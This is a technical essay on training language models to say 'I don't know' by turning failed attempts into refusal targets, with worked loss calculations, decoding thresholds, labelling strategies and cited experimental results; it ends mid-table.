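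The wrong sum is harder to classify. Suppose the model writes 4,817 + 2,638 = 7,454. An odd number plus an even one must be odd, so the error is easy to spot. The model was right to attempt the sum but showed bad judgement in submitting 7,454. Training it to refuse directly after the question would teach it to avoid sums it nearly always gets right, when it should learn to check them. The model may even have the right total in its internal state. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) describes simple classifiers that recovered the first digit of the true sum from a model's internal state with over 90% accuracy, and could do so when the model's own answer was wrong, though the classifiers may have learned to do the addition themselves.

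Suppose the tool times out once in 50 uses, and the model is right 95% of the time when the tool works and 20% when it doesn't. Then p given the question is 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.20, or about 0.94. The timeout is bad luck. But if the model sees the error message and answers anyway, it has made a poor decision, because it now knows the tool has failed. Placing a refusal after the message therefore teaches the right lesson.

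Outcome relabelling handles the false belief correctly. No run of the model would have produced the right answer, so the failure doesn't depend on which tokens were sampled. The model may still have had no way to detect the error. Its answer for Milne's birth year, 1892, had one of the highest internal scores among the wrong answers, so it may have been indistinguishable from the many years the model has learned correctly. The labeller can detect this error in the model's knowledge even though the model can't, and since the labeller chooses the target, "I don't know" is a better one than 1892.

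A failure is bad luck if p stayed above the threshold for as long as the model could still refuse. It is bad judgement if p fell below the threshold, on information that the model had or could easily get, and the model answered anyway. A refusal placed directly after the question is the wrong target for the slip, the sum and the timeout. If it is placed after the reasoning and any error messages, it is wrong only for the slip.

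### Predicting success from the question alone

A model can learn which questions to refuse only if something about a question indicates, before the model answers, how likely it is to succeed. Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to predict P(IK), the probability that the model can answer a question correctly. The predictions were good on the kinds of question used in training. On new kinds, they still separated easier questions from harder ones to some extent, but the probabilities were often inaccurate. The predictions also responded sensibly to added information. For one question about rodeo, adding a relevant article raised the estimate from 18% to 78%.

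Later researchers have mostly used two methods. One is to ask the model for a percentage before it starts, as Kale (2026) did with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in *Beyond Calibration*, and as Khaitan and colleagues did with their conjectures. The other is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts whether the answer will be right from the network's internal activations just after the network has read the question. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes on trivia, and Lugoloobi and colleagues on mathematics and programming.

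The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Source | Model | Questions | Method | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | six open models | trivia | probe | 0.73–0.83 |
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | the same six | trivia | asking | 0.50–0.64 |
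| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | the same six | school mathematics | probe trained on trivia | 0.50–0.60 |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | three Qwen2.5 models, greedy | mathematics | probe | 0.68–0.84 |
| Kale | GPT-5.4 | trivia / mathematics / logic | asking | 0.57 / 0.72 / 0.68 |
| Kale | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | trivia / mathematics / logic | asking | 0.66 / 0.50 / 0.77 |
| Khaitan and colleagues | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 87 open conjectures | asking | 0.71 |

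So the question alone is informative about p, but many failures still go unpredicted. Probes trained on trivia seem to score near chance on school mathematics mainly because they transfer poorly, since probes trained on mathematics do much better there.

Probes partly pick up general difficulty. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, reports an AUROC of 0.84 for Qwen3-8B after four tokens of reasoning, on a mix of easy and hard mathematics problems. The AUROC was 0.77 among the easy problems alone and 0.72 among the hard ones. Afzal and colleagues compared their probe with a classifier that saw only the text. Before any reasoning, the probe judged 60% to 76% of attempts correctly and the text classifier 54% to 69%, where guessing would give 50%. The model's internal state therefore adds some information, but less than the probes' overall scores suggest.

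Longer reasoning can make the outcome harder to predict. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B from low to high and took a majority vote over five answers, accuracy rose from 87% to 92%, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe still reached 0.76 at high effort, so much of the information was there in a form that the simple probe missed. More of the result may also be determined after the model reads the question, which would explain some of the drop.

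Probes usually do better after the model answers than before. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026), probes on five open models scored 0.70 before the answer and 0.76 after it on factual questions, and 0.63 before and 0.72 after on logic.

To apply an attempt threshold, a model needs a roughly accurate estimate of p as well as a good ranking of the problems. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra gave its 87 conjectures an average chance of 62% and solved 9 of them, about 10%. Its ranking was still useful, since it solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more and 5 of the other 70. Khaitan and colleagues had let the model choose problems it rated at 50% or more, so at a threshold of one half it would have attempted all 87.

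Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found the same overconfidence in every Llama, GPT and Claude model they tested on 1,140 programming tasks. They then offered the models a series of nine contracts. Each contract paid $1 for a success and cost $1 for a failure, so the threshold was one half. Each model could solve about half of the tasks. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour after failures and earned roughly nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half of the contracts, and its profits rose, although it got no better at telling which tasks it could solve. All the models chose more or less rationally given their own estimates of p, but those estimates were too high.

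## The argument that relabelling teaches luck, premise by premise

The objection to outcome relabelling has four steps:

1. Whether an attempt fails depends partly on chance.
2. The result of that one attempt decides whether the target is an answer or a refusal.
3. Training makes the model reproduce its targets.
4. So the model learns to abstain according to luck.

The argument's first two steps describe the methods accurately enough. The third is flawed because a model can reproduce its targets as a set without reproducing the luck behind any one of them. A weaker objection to relabelling still applies, about how the model uses the probabilities it has learned.

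### How much of a result is chance

In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the result of a single try with the success rate over many samples. Some questions a model got wrong on one try had success rates close to 1, and some it got right had rates close to 0.

Suppose we estimate p, a model's chance of solving a problem, from a single answer, as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared error is (1 − p)² with probability p and p² with probability 1 − p, which averages p(1 − p). That is 0.25 when p is one half and zero when p is 0 or 1. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Yang, Wu and colleagues report averages of 0.054 for Qwen3-8B, 0.035 for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and 0.024 for gpt-oss-20b. These figures are low because each model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong on most of the problems.

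They also trained probes to estimate p from each model's activations. The probes' errors were 0.047, 0.037 and 0.022, so one attempt at a problem gave about as accurate an estimate of p as a probe that had no data from attempts at that problem.

Chance therefore matters mainly for questions in the middle, such as the birthplace question with p = 0.7.

### One result per target

*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes the first stage of R-Tuning as finding the questions that the model "cannot answer correctly". In fact, this stage finds the questions that the model did not answer correctly on one try. The difference is small with greedy decoding, but with sampling, a question that the model answers correctly 70% of the time has a 30% chance of being counted as one it "cannot" answer.

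So the second step is true of each target, but the model trains on many targets. If the researchers ask 10,000 questions, each with p = 0.7, about 3,000 will get refusals as targets. Which 3,000 is a matter of luck, but the total would rarely differ from 3,000 by more than 100 or so.

### What the model learns from mixed targets

Imagine that those 10,000 questions all look equally hard to the model, so that it has to give them a single probability of refusing, q. With unlimited data, a share 1 − p of the targets are refusals and a share p are answers. If we leave aside how the model words its answers, the average loss is

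L(q) = −(1 − p) log q − p log(1 − q).

Raising q lowers the first term and raises the second. The slope is

dL/dq = −(1 − p)/q + p/(1 − q),

which is zero only at q = 1 − p. When p is 0.7, the loss is 0.76 at q = 0.1, 0.61 at q = 0.3 and 0.69 at q = 0.5, and it grows without limit as q approaches 0 or 1. The model with the lowest loss therefore refuses 30% of the time.

*Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* (2024) makes the general point. If each target has a weight equal to its intended probability, maximising the likelihood of the targets amounts to matching their distribution, because the only other term in the loss doesn't depend on the model. Squared error leads to the same place. Yang, Wu and colleagues prove a result that, for a single question and a forecast s, comes to

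E[(s − result)²] = (s − p)² + p(1 − p),

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The luck is all in the last term. No choice of s changes that term, so the best forecast is still p.

The 1 − p result is exact if every token in the training set counts equally. If the training code first averages the loss within each example, a token in a short target gets more weight than one in a long target. If answers are twice as long as refusals and p = 0.7, the loss is then lowest at q = 0.46 instead of 0.30.

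The p in the formula is the success rate across questions the model can't tell apart. Suppose a model is right about 90% of politicians born in cities and 50% of those born in villages, and the training set has equal numbers of each. If the model can't tell from a name which group someone belongs to, it will refuse 30% of the time for both. If it learns to tell them apart, its refusal rate will move to 10% for those born in cities and 50% for those born in villages.

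Kadavath and colleagues ran a nearly direct test when they trained their predictor of P(IK), the probability that a model knows the answer. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and made one label from each answer. A question with 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones contributed 20 "I know" labels and 10 "I don't know" labels. This resembles outcome relabelling, except that the labels trained a separate numerical output instead of the words of a reply. On new trivia questions, the predicted probabilities closely matched the share of right answers.

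There is evidence that a model can learn such probabilities through its text as well. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, fine-tuned 12 models to produce random numbers from a distribution named in the prompt. In one version, each target was a single random draw. The models' outputs came much closer to the intended distributions, even for types of distribution absent from the training data, and the error typically fell by a factor of two to four.

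Another version used the full set of probabilities as the target. It took 189 updates, compared with 1,988 for single draws, but the two performed about equally well when Baldelli and colleagues gave them the same number of updates. Both versions also made many of the models worse at arithmetic problems. In one respect, the task was easier than learning when to refuse, because the prompt stated the distribution, while a model learning to refuse has to work out p from its own knowledge.

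### What carries over to a new question

The fourth step is false for new questions. Suppose the trained model is asked about a politician who was not in the training set. The random draws that decided the old labels won't recur, and the draw that will decide this attempt hasn't happened yet. The model can respond only to features of the question and of its own internal state, such as how familiar the name is, so only difficulty that those features predict can carry over from the old labels. The model can't learn to refuse just the attempts that would have been unlucky, because nothing distinguishes them in advance.

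Luck can still affect what the model learns if it memorises individual labels or trains on too few of them. In Guan and colleagues' procedure, the model can also respond to signs in its reasoning that the attempt has gone wrong, which is good judgement rather than luck.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) adds to the evidence that probes can detect such difficulty. The researchers trained small probes on roughly 10,000 answers that two GLM models gave to forecasting questions, without changing the models. On test questions, the probes' estimates of the chance that an answer was right were better calibrated than the probabilities the models stated in words.

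A predictor that learns to estimate difficulty on one kind of question can do badly on another. When Kadavath and colleagues trained their predictor on trivia alone, it gave uniformly low probabilities that the model would answer correctly on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. Adding LAMBADA and two other tasks to the training data fixed this.

Guan and colleagues saw a worse failure in a supervised method they used for comparison. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of correct solutions and refusals for Countdown. The model refused 35% of the time on Countdown but 95% of the time on Sudoku, where it got nothing right. The original model was right on 47% of its Sudoku attempts. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also notes, in a summary of earlier research, that fine-tuning struggles to make abstention generalise across domains. Luck probably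 didn't cause these failures. The models seem to have learned signs of difficulty, or habits of refusing, that suit one domain and not another.

### Refusing 30% of the time

A model that has learned p perfectly can still use it badly. If it samples its responses, it refuses with probability 1 − p, which psychologists call probability matching. Under the attempt threshold, it should either always attempt or always refuse at a given p.

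If a right answer scores 1, a refusal 0 and an error −1, an attempt at p = 0.7 scores 0.40 on average. A model that refuses 30% of the time can't limit its refusals to the attempts that would have failed, so it still averages 0.40 on the 70% of questions it attempts, and 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.28 overall.

| p | Never refuse | Refuse with probability 1 − p | Apply the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.80 | −0.08 | 0 |
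| 0.3 | −0.40 | −0.12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

With these payoffs, a matching model scores at most 0.125 points per question less than a model that applies the threshold, and on hard questions it does far better than a model that never refuses. On a test with questions spread evenly over all success rates, never refusing would average 0 points, matching 0.17 and applying the threshold 0.25, so matching would achieve two thirds of the threshold's gain over never refusing.

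These sums assume that when the model attempts a new question, it is still right 70% of the time. It could do better on the training questions, because every answer used as a target is correct. It would reach the lowest loss on them by giving the right town 70% of the time, refusing 30% of the time and never naming a wrong town. But it would do this by memorising the answers to those questions, which won't help it with a new politician.

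### Greedy decoding and the cost of an error

Suppose the model uses greedy decoding, all refusals begin with one token, and all answers begin with another. The model picks the more probable token, so it refuses when 1 − p is greater than p, that is, when p is below one half. With payoffs of 1, 0 and −1, this is the right threshold.

The threshold stays at one half however large the penalty for an error. If an error loses 3 points, the model should attempt only questions with p above 3/4. It will still attempt those with p = 0.6, averaging 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points, when refusing would have scored 0. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains this by treating decoding as a decision problem with a loss function. Choosing the most probable output is the right rule if every wrong output is equally bad, but here a needless refusal and a wrong answer are not equally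 bad.

Researchers could correct the threshold by repeating refusals in the training data. If each refusal appears w times, a greedy model refuses when w(1 − p) > p, or equivalently when p < w/(1 + w). Setting w to 3 moves the threshold to 3/4. In general, when a refusal earns 0 points and an error loses c points, researchers should include each refusal c times.

Developers could also change the decoding. *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to begin every refusal with a special token. The model refuses whenever the probability of that token is above a cut-off that the user chooses. If the probability is 1 − p, a cut-off of 1/4 means the model attempts an answer only when p is at least 3/4. The user can change the cut-off without retraining. Jain and colleagues point out that developers would otherwise have to change the balance of refusals in the data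 and train again, which is expensive.

However, they trained on refusals grouped by type of request, such as incomplete or unsafe ones, so their experiments don't show whether the token's probability would track p after outcome relabelling. They also warn that the probability may not be perfectly calibrated, so they try a range of cut-offs.

### One refusal, many ways to answer

A greedy model's threshold also depends on how many wordings each kind of response has. Suppose the model has three equally common ways of giving the right town, beginning "Springfield", "He was born" and "The politician", each with a probability of 0.7/3, or about 0.23. "I don't know", at 0.30, is now the most probable response, so the model refuses a question that it should attempt if the threshold is one half. With k equally common openings for the answer and a single refusal phrase, the model refuses unless p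 is above k/(k + 1), which is 3/4 for three openings and 0.9 for nine.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, describe this problem in multiple-choice tests, where "computer" and "PC" can split the probability of the same answer. According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), the split is harmless if the total probability of all other strings is smaller than the gap between the top two choices. The birthplace example doesn't meet this condition, because the gap between "I don't know" and any one wording of the answer is 0.07, and the other two wordings have a combined probability of 0.47.

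Early chatbots had an obvious form of this problem. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015) reports that they tended to give bland replies such as "I don't know". Only 0.45% of the sentences in one training set of subtitles contained that phrase, but each more specific reply was much rarer.

Better training wouldn't necessarily help. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) describes a hypothetical sentence with 20 equally good translations, and a training set in which a share ε of the examples have one of 10 bad outputs instead. A perfectly trained model's most probable output is a good translation if ε is below 1/3. But a scientific abstract might have 2¹⁰⁰ good versions, and then one bad example in a trillion is enough to make a bad output the most probable. A model that sampled its responses would almost never produce that output.

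Yoshida and colleagues also searched for the most probable complete output of several real models. For LLaMA-7B, this was an empty reply for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. Most of the exceptions were factual questions with a single answer, which suggests that the problem is smaller for questions like the birthplace one. It is also smaller for greedy decoding, which compares only the next token, so wordings that begin with the same token don't compete at the first step.

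The effect can also favour answering. R-Tuning-R spreads its refusals over sixteen phrases. If these were equally common and all began differently, and the answer had only one wording, a greedy model would attempt any question with p above 1/17. The shift would be smaller if some phrases shared their first words.

### Learning only from the winners

One family of methods does teach luck in the way the four steps describe. Researchers record many plays of a game and train a model to predict which action the player took, given the situation and the final score. To use the model, they specify a high score and have it take the action it predicts. The model therefore imitates whatever players did in high-scoring plays, even if those players were just lucky.

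Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, illustrate this with a game that has three actions. One pays 1 for certain. Another pays 1 half the time and −6 on average otherwise, which comes to −2.5 overall. The last is a gamble that never pays exactly 1. Suppose a random player tries each action 100 times:

1. The score is 1 in 150 plays, made up of 100 sure payments and 50 lucky gambles.
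2. A model that imitates those 150 plays gambles a third of the time.
3. Its average score is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17, although it could have had 1 every time.

A million plays would have the same proportions, so collecting more data doesn't help.

Paster and colleagues prove that a model with unlimited data and capacity can reliably reach a goal by this kind of imitation if and only if knowing that a play reached the goal gives no extra information about how chance events turned out. The gambling game fails this test because the gamble never loses in the selected plays. In *Dichotomy of Control*, Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) used a counterexample to expose an error in an earlier version of the proof. The corrected theorem requires a model that takes the whole history of a play into account.

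As a remedy, *You Can't Count on Luck* replaces each play's score with the average score of a cluster of plays. A neural network sorts the plays into clusters, and a penalty discourages it from using information about how chance events turned out. In the gambling game, each cluster could contain all the plays of one action. All 100 plays of the gamble would then be labelled −2.5, whether they won or lost, and a model asked for a score of 1 would take the sure payment.

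In the experiments, imitation based on raw scores averaged −0.02 in this game, and the version based on averages scored 1.0. In a simplified form of 2048, a puzzle in which new tiles appear at random, the raw-score version scored 0.57 and the averaging version 0.81. Increasing the data from 5% to 100% of 5 million steps did not improve the raw-score version. The averaging version also scored 0.99 at Connect Four against an opponent who sometimes failed to block. The improvement there is hard to judge because the raw-score result is 0.8 in the paper's main table but no more than 0.2 in its text.

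Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues use a starker example, in which one action has a 1% chance of giving a reward of 100 and another always gives 10. A model asked for 100 picks the first, which is worth 1 on average. In their method, the label may contain information about the player's later actions but none about chance events or chance rewards. They object to labelling plays with average scores because two different ways of playing can have the same average, and the model would then blend them. They also credit Brandfonbrener and colleagues with showing that imitation based on scores needs a nearly deterministic environment to match the guarantees of other methods.

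Outcome relabelling keeps failures in the data, unlike methods that train a model only on the questions it answered correctly. With those methods, every target is an answer, so a lucky success on a question the model gets right 10% of the time looks the same as a routine success on one it gets right 90% of the time. Relabelling turns each failure into a refusal, so the share of refusals among similar questions shows how often the model fails at them.

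We can apply the same idea to the gambling game, leaving out the gamble that never pays 1, by relabelling the 50 losing plays as "take the sure payment" instead of discarding them. The training set then has 150 sure payments and 50 gambles, so the model gambles a quarter of the time. Its average score rises from −0.17 to 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−2.5) = 0.125, still far below 1. The sure payment is worth as much as a win, so the attempt threshold is 1 and the model should never gamble. But the 50 lucky gambles are still in the data as examples to follow, because the labels depend on how often the gamble lost, not on how much it lost.

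## How many attempts a label needs

Even if luck averages out over many similar questions, each label still depends on a single result. At a threshold of one half, the birthplace question with p = 0.7 gets the wrong label 30% of the time.

Researchers can reduce that error rate by asking several times and following the majority. They have to sample the answers, since greedy decoding would only repeat the first one. With an odd number n of attempts, most of them fail with probability

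P(wrong label) = Σ C(n, k) (1 − p)ᵏ pⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k attempts fail. For three attempts at p = 0.7, this is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216, or about 22%. Five attempts bring it down to 16% and nine to 10%.

*Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) applies the same formula to people who sometimes mislabel data. Going from one labeller to three helps noticeably if each is right 70% of the time, but going from three to eleven adds little if each is right 90% of the time.

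Extra attempts help little when p is near the threshold. Reducing the share of wrong labels to 5% takes 15 attempts at p = 0.7, about 65 at p = 0.6 and nearly 270 at p = 0.55.

### What a wrong label costs

The labels that are hardest to get right also matter least. With payoffs of 1, 0 and −1, an attempt is worth 2p − 1 on average, so a needless refusal loses that much. One attempt produces a refusal label with probability 1 − p. If the model then does what the label teaches, the expected loss is

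(1 − p)(2p − 1) = −2p² + 3p − 1.

The slope, 3 − 4p, is zero at p = 0.75, where the loss reaches its maximum of 0.125, the same as for probability matching.

| p | Loss from refusing | Wrong labels, 1 attempt | Wrong labels, 9 attempts | Expected loss, 1 attempt | Expected loss, 9 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 45% | 38% | 0.045 | 0.038 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 40% | 27% | 0.080 | 0.053 |
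| 0.70 | 0.40 | 30% | 10% | 0.120 | 0.040 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 25% | 5% | 0.125 | 0.024 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.080 | 0.001 |

Using nine attempts instead of one reduces the expected loss by 0.10 points at p = 0.75, but by less than 0.01 at p = 0.55. The expected loss is at most 0.087 with three attempts and 0.054 with nine, whatever p is.

The result for lucky successes is symmetric. When p is below one half, a single attempt produces an answer label with probability p, and attempting loses 1 − 2p compared with refusing. The expected loss is p(1 − 2p), which also peaks at 0.125, but at p = 0.25.

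Labelling by majority is right only when the threshold is one half. Suppose a wrong answer loses 3 points, so the threshold is 3/4 and the model should refuse at p = 0.7. One attempt gives the wrong label 70% of the time, and a majority of nine gives it 90% of the time, so extra attempts make the labels worse. The researchers should require more than three quarters of the attempts to be right, which means at least 7 out of 9. That rule still gives the wrong label 46% of the time, because 0.7 is so close to the threshold, but each wrong label loses only 0.2 points on average.

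### Demanding that every attempt agree

Some researchers drop questions that the model gets right only some of the time. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tests a version of R-Tuning that samples ten answers to each question and keeps the question only if all ten are right or all ten are wrong. If the model's chance of answering correctly is p = 0.9, the question has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of being kept as answerable. At p = 0.7, the chance is about 3%. The filter therefore discards most of the questions that the model answers well but not perfectly, although An and colleagues found a small gain from using it.

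Their own method keeps the questions about which a probe is most confident, but this filter can be too strict. They tested Qwen3-8B on trivia, using a measure out of 100 that combines answering well and refusing well. The model scored 75.4 when they kept three quarters of the questions, 77.6 when they kept a quarter, and 68.1 when they kept a sixteenth. They attribute the drop at a sixteenth to having too little data.

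In *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026), the researchers ask Llama 3.2-3B each question five times and add an "I don't know" marker after the correct answer in the target only if all five attempts fail. If the model has probability p of answering correctly on each attempt, the question gets the marker 59% of the time at p = 0.1, 33% at p = 0.2 and 17% at p = 0.3. A question is more likely than not to get the marker only if p is below about 0.13, so the rule suits a threshold much lower than one half.

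On HaluEval, a set of general questions, a model trained with R-Tuning added the marker to 50% of its correct answers. A model trained with the five-attempt rule and equal weight on every example added it to 22%. Less noisy labels may explain part of this drop, but a rule that assigns fewer markers would reduce needless ones even if its labels were just as noisy.

Extra attempts don't correct a grader that keeps making the same mistake. In a check on 500 HaluEval answers, a program that looked for an exact match agreed with a human grader 63% of the time, while a language model acting as judge agreed 93% of the time. The exact-match program marked all five of the model's attempts wrong on 67% of the training questions, compared with 48% for the judge. So even with five attempts at each question, the choice of grader changed the label of about a fifth of them.

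### When luck averages out and when a model memorises it

Nine attempts at one question give the same evidence about p as one attempt at each of nine questions that are indistinguishable to the model, so luck can average out even if each question is attempted only once.

A question about a politician contains a name that may appear nowhere else in the training set, and the model can associate the refusal with that name instead of with whatever makes such questions hard. Training favours this because memorising every label can bring the loss close to zero, which learning only the average refusal rate can't do. Memorising is easier when there are few questions, their wording is distinctive and training goes over them many times.

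In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) observed small language models change from averaging to memorising. They trained a model on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers and gave 5% of them wrong totals. After 4,000 training steps, the model gave the correct total for nearly all the mislabelled sums, although it had never seen those totals in training. From about step 5,000, it began to reproduce the wrong totals. By the end, it had memorised almost all of them and still added new numbers almost perfectly.

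The model could still add the mislabelled numbers. Du and colleagues read out the answer forming at each layer and found the correct first digit about half the time at the second layer. By the third, the memorised digit had replaced it. So a model can memorise an unlucky refusal for one politician and still respond sensibly to another. But Du and colleagues warn that generalisation eventually collapses as the share of wrong labels grows, and outcome relabelling at p = 0.7 produces six times the share in their experiment.

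Stopping training early may not always prevent memorisation. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. The networks learned the wrong labels slightly sooner than the right ones. The difference may be because Liu and Lu used the whole training set for every update, whereas An and colleagues, for example, fine-tune on 16 examples at a time.

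Liu and Lu also found that a network could learn the rule even when its answers were poor. With 80% of the labels wrong, filtering the network's weights to keep only the dominant frequencies recovered near-perfect accuracy on new sums. Stronger regularisation, which limits how large the weights can grow, made it harder for networks to memorise the wrong labels.

These were small networks trained from scratch, but fine-tuned language models also memorise. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a model that went over its training data 20 times at a low learning rate. Its accuracy on test questions stayed above 70%, but its perplexity rose to 16, which means it typically gave each token of the reference answers a probability of about 1 in 16. Memorisation could damage a model that has to refuse with probability 1 − p in the same way, and an accuracy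 test might not reveal it.

How many training passes are safe depends on what the examples teach. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) recommends adding fresh examples and training for about two passes. In all 12 of its comparisons on larger training sets, four passes gave a higher loss than the better of one or two. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that more repetition helped when the examples were long worked solutions. With the number of updates fixed, Olmo3-7B did better on mathematics and science questions after many passes over a few solutions than after fewer passes over more of them, and the gains tapered off only at around 32 to 64 passes. Memorising a good solution does little harm, but a model shouldn't memorise a refusal written because of bad luck. For relabelled failures, two passes over fresh questions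 therefore seems safer.

### More attempts or more questions

Suppose researchers can afford B attempts and make k at each question, so they cover B/k questions. They want the model to learn the average success rate of a group that it can't tell apart. Let σ² be the average variance of a single attempt, p(1 − p), and s the variance of the true success rates within the group. The variance of the estimated average is

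(s + σ²/k) ÷ (B/k) = (ks + σ²)/B.

This grows with k unless every question has the same p. Repeating a question reduces only the error from luck in the attempts, while adding a new question also makes the sample more representative of the group. For example, if questions about politicians' birthplaces have an average p of 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1, then s is 0.01 and σ² is 0.20. With 1,000 attempts, asking 1,000 questions once each gives a typical error of 1.4 percentage points, and asking 100 questions ten times each gives 1.7.

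The formula assumes that the model averages perfectly, which real learners don't always do. Sheng and colleagues compared the two strategies using decision trees, a simpler kind of classifier, and deliberately corrupted labels. On a set of mushroom descriptions, with 100 examples and labels that were right 60% of the time, getting more labels for the same examples worked better than getting new examples. With 50 examples and labels that were right 80% of the time, new examples worked better.

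Their results also depend on what a new example costs. When an unlabelled example cost three times as much as a label and labels were right 60% of the time, five labels per example beat one on 11 of 12 data sets and tied on the other. Trivia questions with known answers are plentiful, so a training set for refusals can usually grow cheaply. Writing a new set of specialist questions would be expensive, so repeated attempts would be a better use of money. In reinforcement learning, the extra attempts may already exist. Guan and colleagues sample 16 for each puzzle, and requiring more than half to be right would give the wrong label only 7% of the time at p = 0.7.

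Researchers can also choose which questions to repeat. Sheng and colleagues found that repeating those with the most mixed results eventually did worse than spreading labels evenly. The method kept adding labels to a small set of examples and never revisited those whose first few labels agreed but were wrong. Even three matching labels leave considerable doubt. If each label is right 60% of the time and both classes are equally likely beforehand, the probability that three matching labels are right is 0.6³/(0.6³ + 0.4³), or 77%.

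Their best method combined a better estimate of that doubt with the uncertainty of models trained on the data so far. Its average accuracy was 79.5%, compared with 73.7% for spreading the labels evenly. For refusals, the choice of which questions to repeat should also depend on how much harm an error would do. A question with p = 0.5 will keep giving mixed results however often the researchers repeat it, but at a threshold of one half its label makes no difference.

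A reasonable plan is therefore to attempt many questions once, as R-Tuning does, and make only a few training passes over them. Repeated attempts are most useful for questions with few similar questions in the training set, especially if p seems to be around 0.75 or 0.25.

### Keeping the minority results

After nine attempts, researchers can write one label based on the majority or train on all nine results. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, compare these options mathematically for simple classifiers. If the classifier can represent the labellers' true probabilities, the variance of the learned boundary falls roughly in proportion to 1/m when training on all m labels, but only 1/√m when training on majority labels. Majority labels also make the classifier increasingly overconfident as m grows, because it learns how often a majority is right instead of how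 often one labeller is.

Majority labels have an advantage when the classifier is a poor match for the way people label. Additional labellers may then help little when the classifier is trained on all the labels, but they still bring the slower improvement when it is trained on majority labels.

Cheng and colleagues tested this on 108 photographs of two similar species of blue bird, with 39 labels each. Using every label gave lower error and better probabilities. On 10,000 everyday images with about 50 labels each, using every label made little difference, since people were unanimous on more than 80% of them. On the 441 hardest images, using every label again worked better.

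The better way to label refusals depends on how the developers will use the model. At p = 0.7, a model that learns from every result refuses 30% of the time, and one that learns from majorities of nine refuses 10% of the time. If the model samples its responses, majority labels raise the average score from 0.28 to 0.36. But they would distort an adjustable cut-off like the one for Jain and colleagues' refusal token. A cut-off of 1/4, meant to make the model refuse when p is below 3/4, would make it refuse only when p is below 0.61, so it would attempt many questions it should refuse.

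### Borrowing evidence from similar questions

Researchers who have only a few attempts per question can combine each question's own success rate with the average for similar questions. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls extreme estimates towards the average. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Variance*, use it to estimate average rewards in reinforcement learning, where even large companies often sample 16 or fewer responses per question. Their basic estimate is

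(1 − λ) × the question's own rate + λ × the group's rate, with λ = v/(s + v),

where v is the average variance that luck adds to a question's own rate, and s is again the variance of the true rates. The group counts for more when the attempts are few or the questions are alike.

For the politicians, a single attempt has an average variance of 0.20, so with five attempts v is 0.04. Since s is 0.01, λ is 0.04/0.05 = 0.8. If the model gets 2 of 5 attempts right for one politician, the majority label is a refusal. But the combined estimate is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.64, so at a threshold of one half the target should be an answer. The average squared error is 0.04 for the question's own rate, 0.01 for the group's rate and 0.008 for the combination.

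Shrinkage can hide a question that doesn't belong in its group. If the model gets 0 out of 5 right, the combined estimate is still 0.56, which favours attempting. But five failures in a row have only about a 1 in 400 chance at p = 0.7, so the model more likely has a false belief about this politician. The researchers should check such cases separately.

The group's rate gets much less weight when the questions differ widely. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* gives the spread of results on HaluEval, from which we can estimate an average p of 0.31, with s about 0.12 and a single-attempt variance of about 0.10. λ is then only 0.14 with five attempts and 0.45 with one. After a single attempt, a wrong answer gives an estimate of 0.14 and a right answer gives 0.69. At a threshold of one half, these estimates lead to the same labels as outcome relabelling. At a threshold of three quarters,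 the target is a refusal even if the attempt was right.

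## Contradictory targets and inconsistent refusals

Labels based on a few attempts can contradict one another. A training set, or the model trained on it, can be incoherent in four ways.

| Incoherence | Example | Usual cause |
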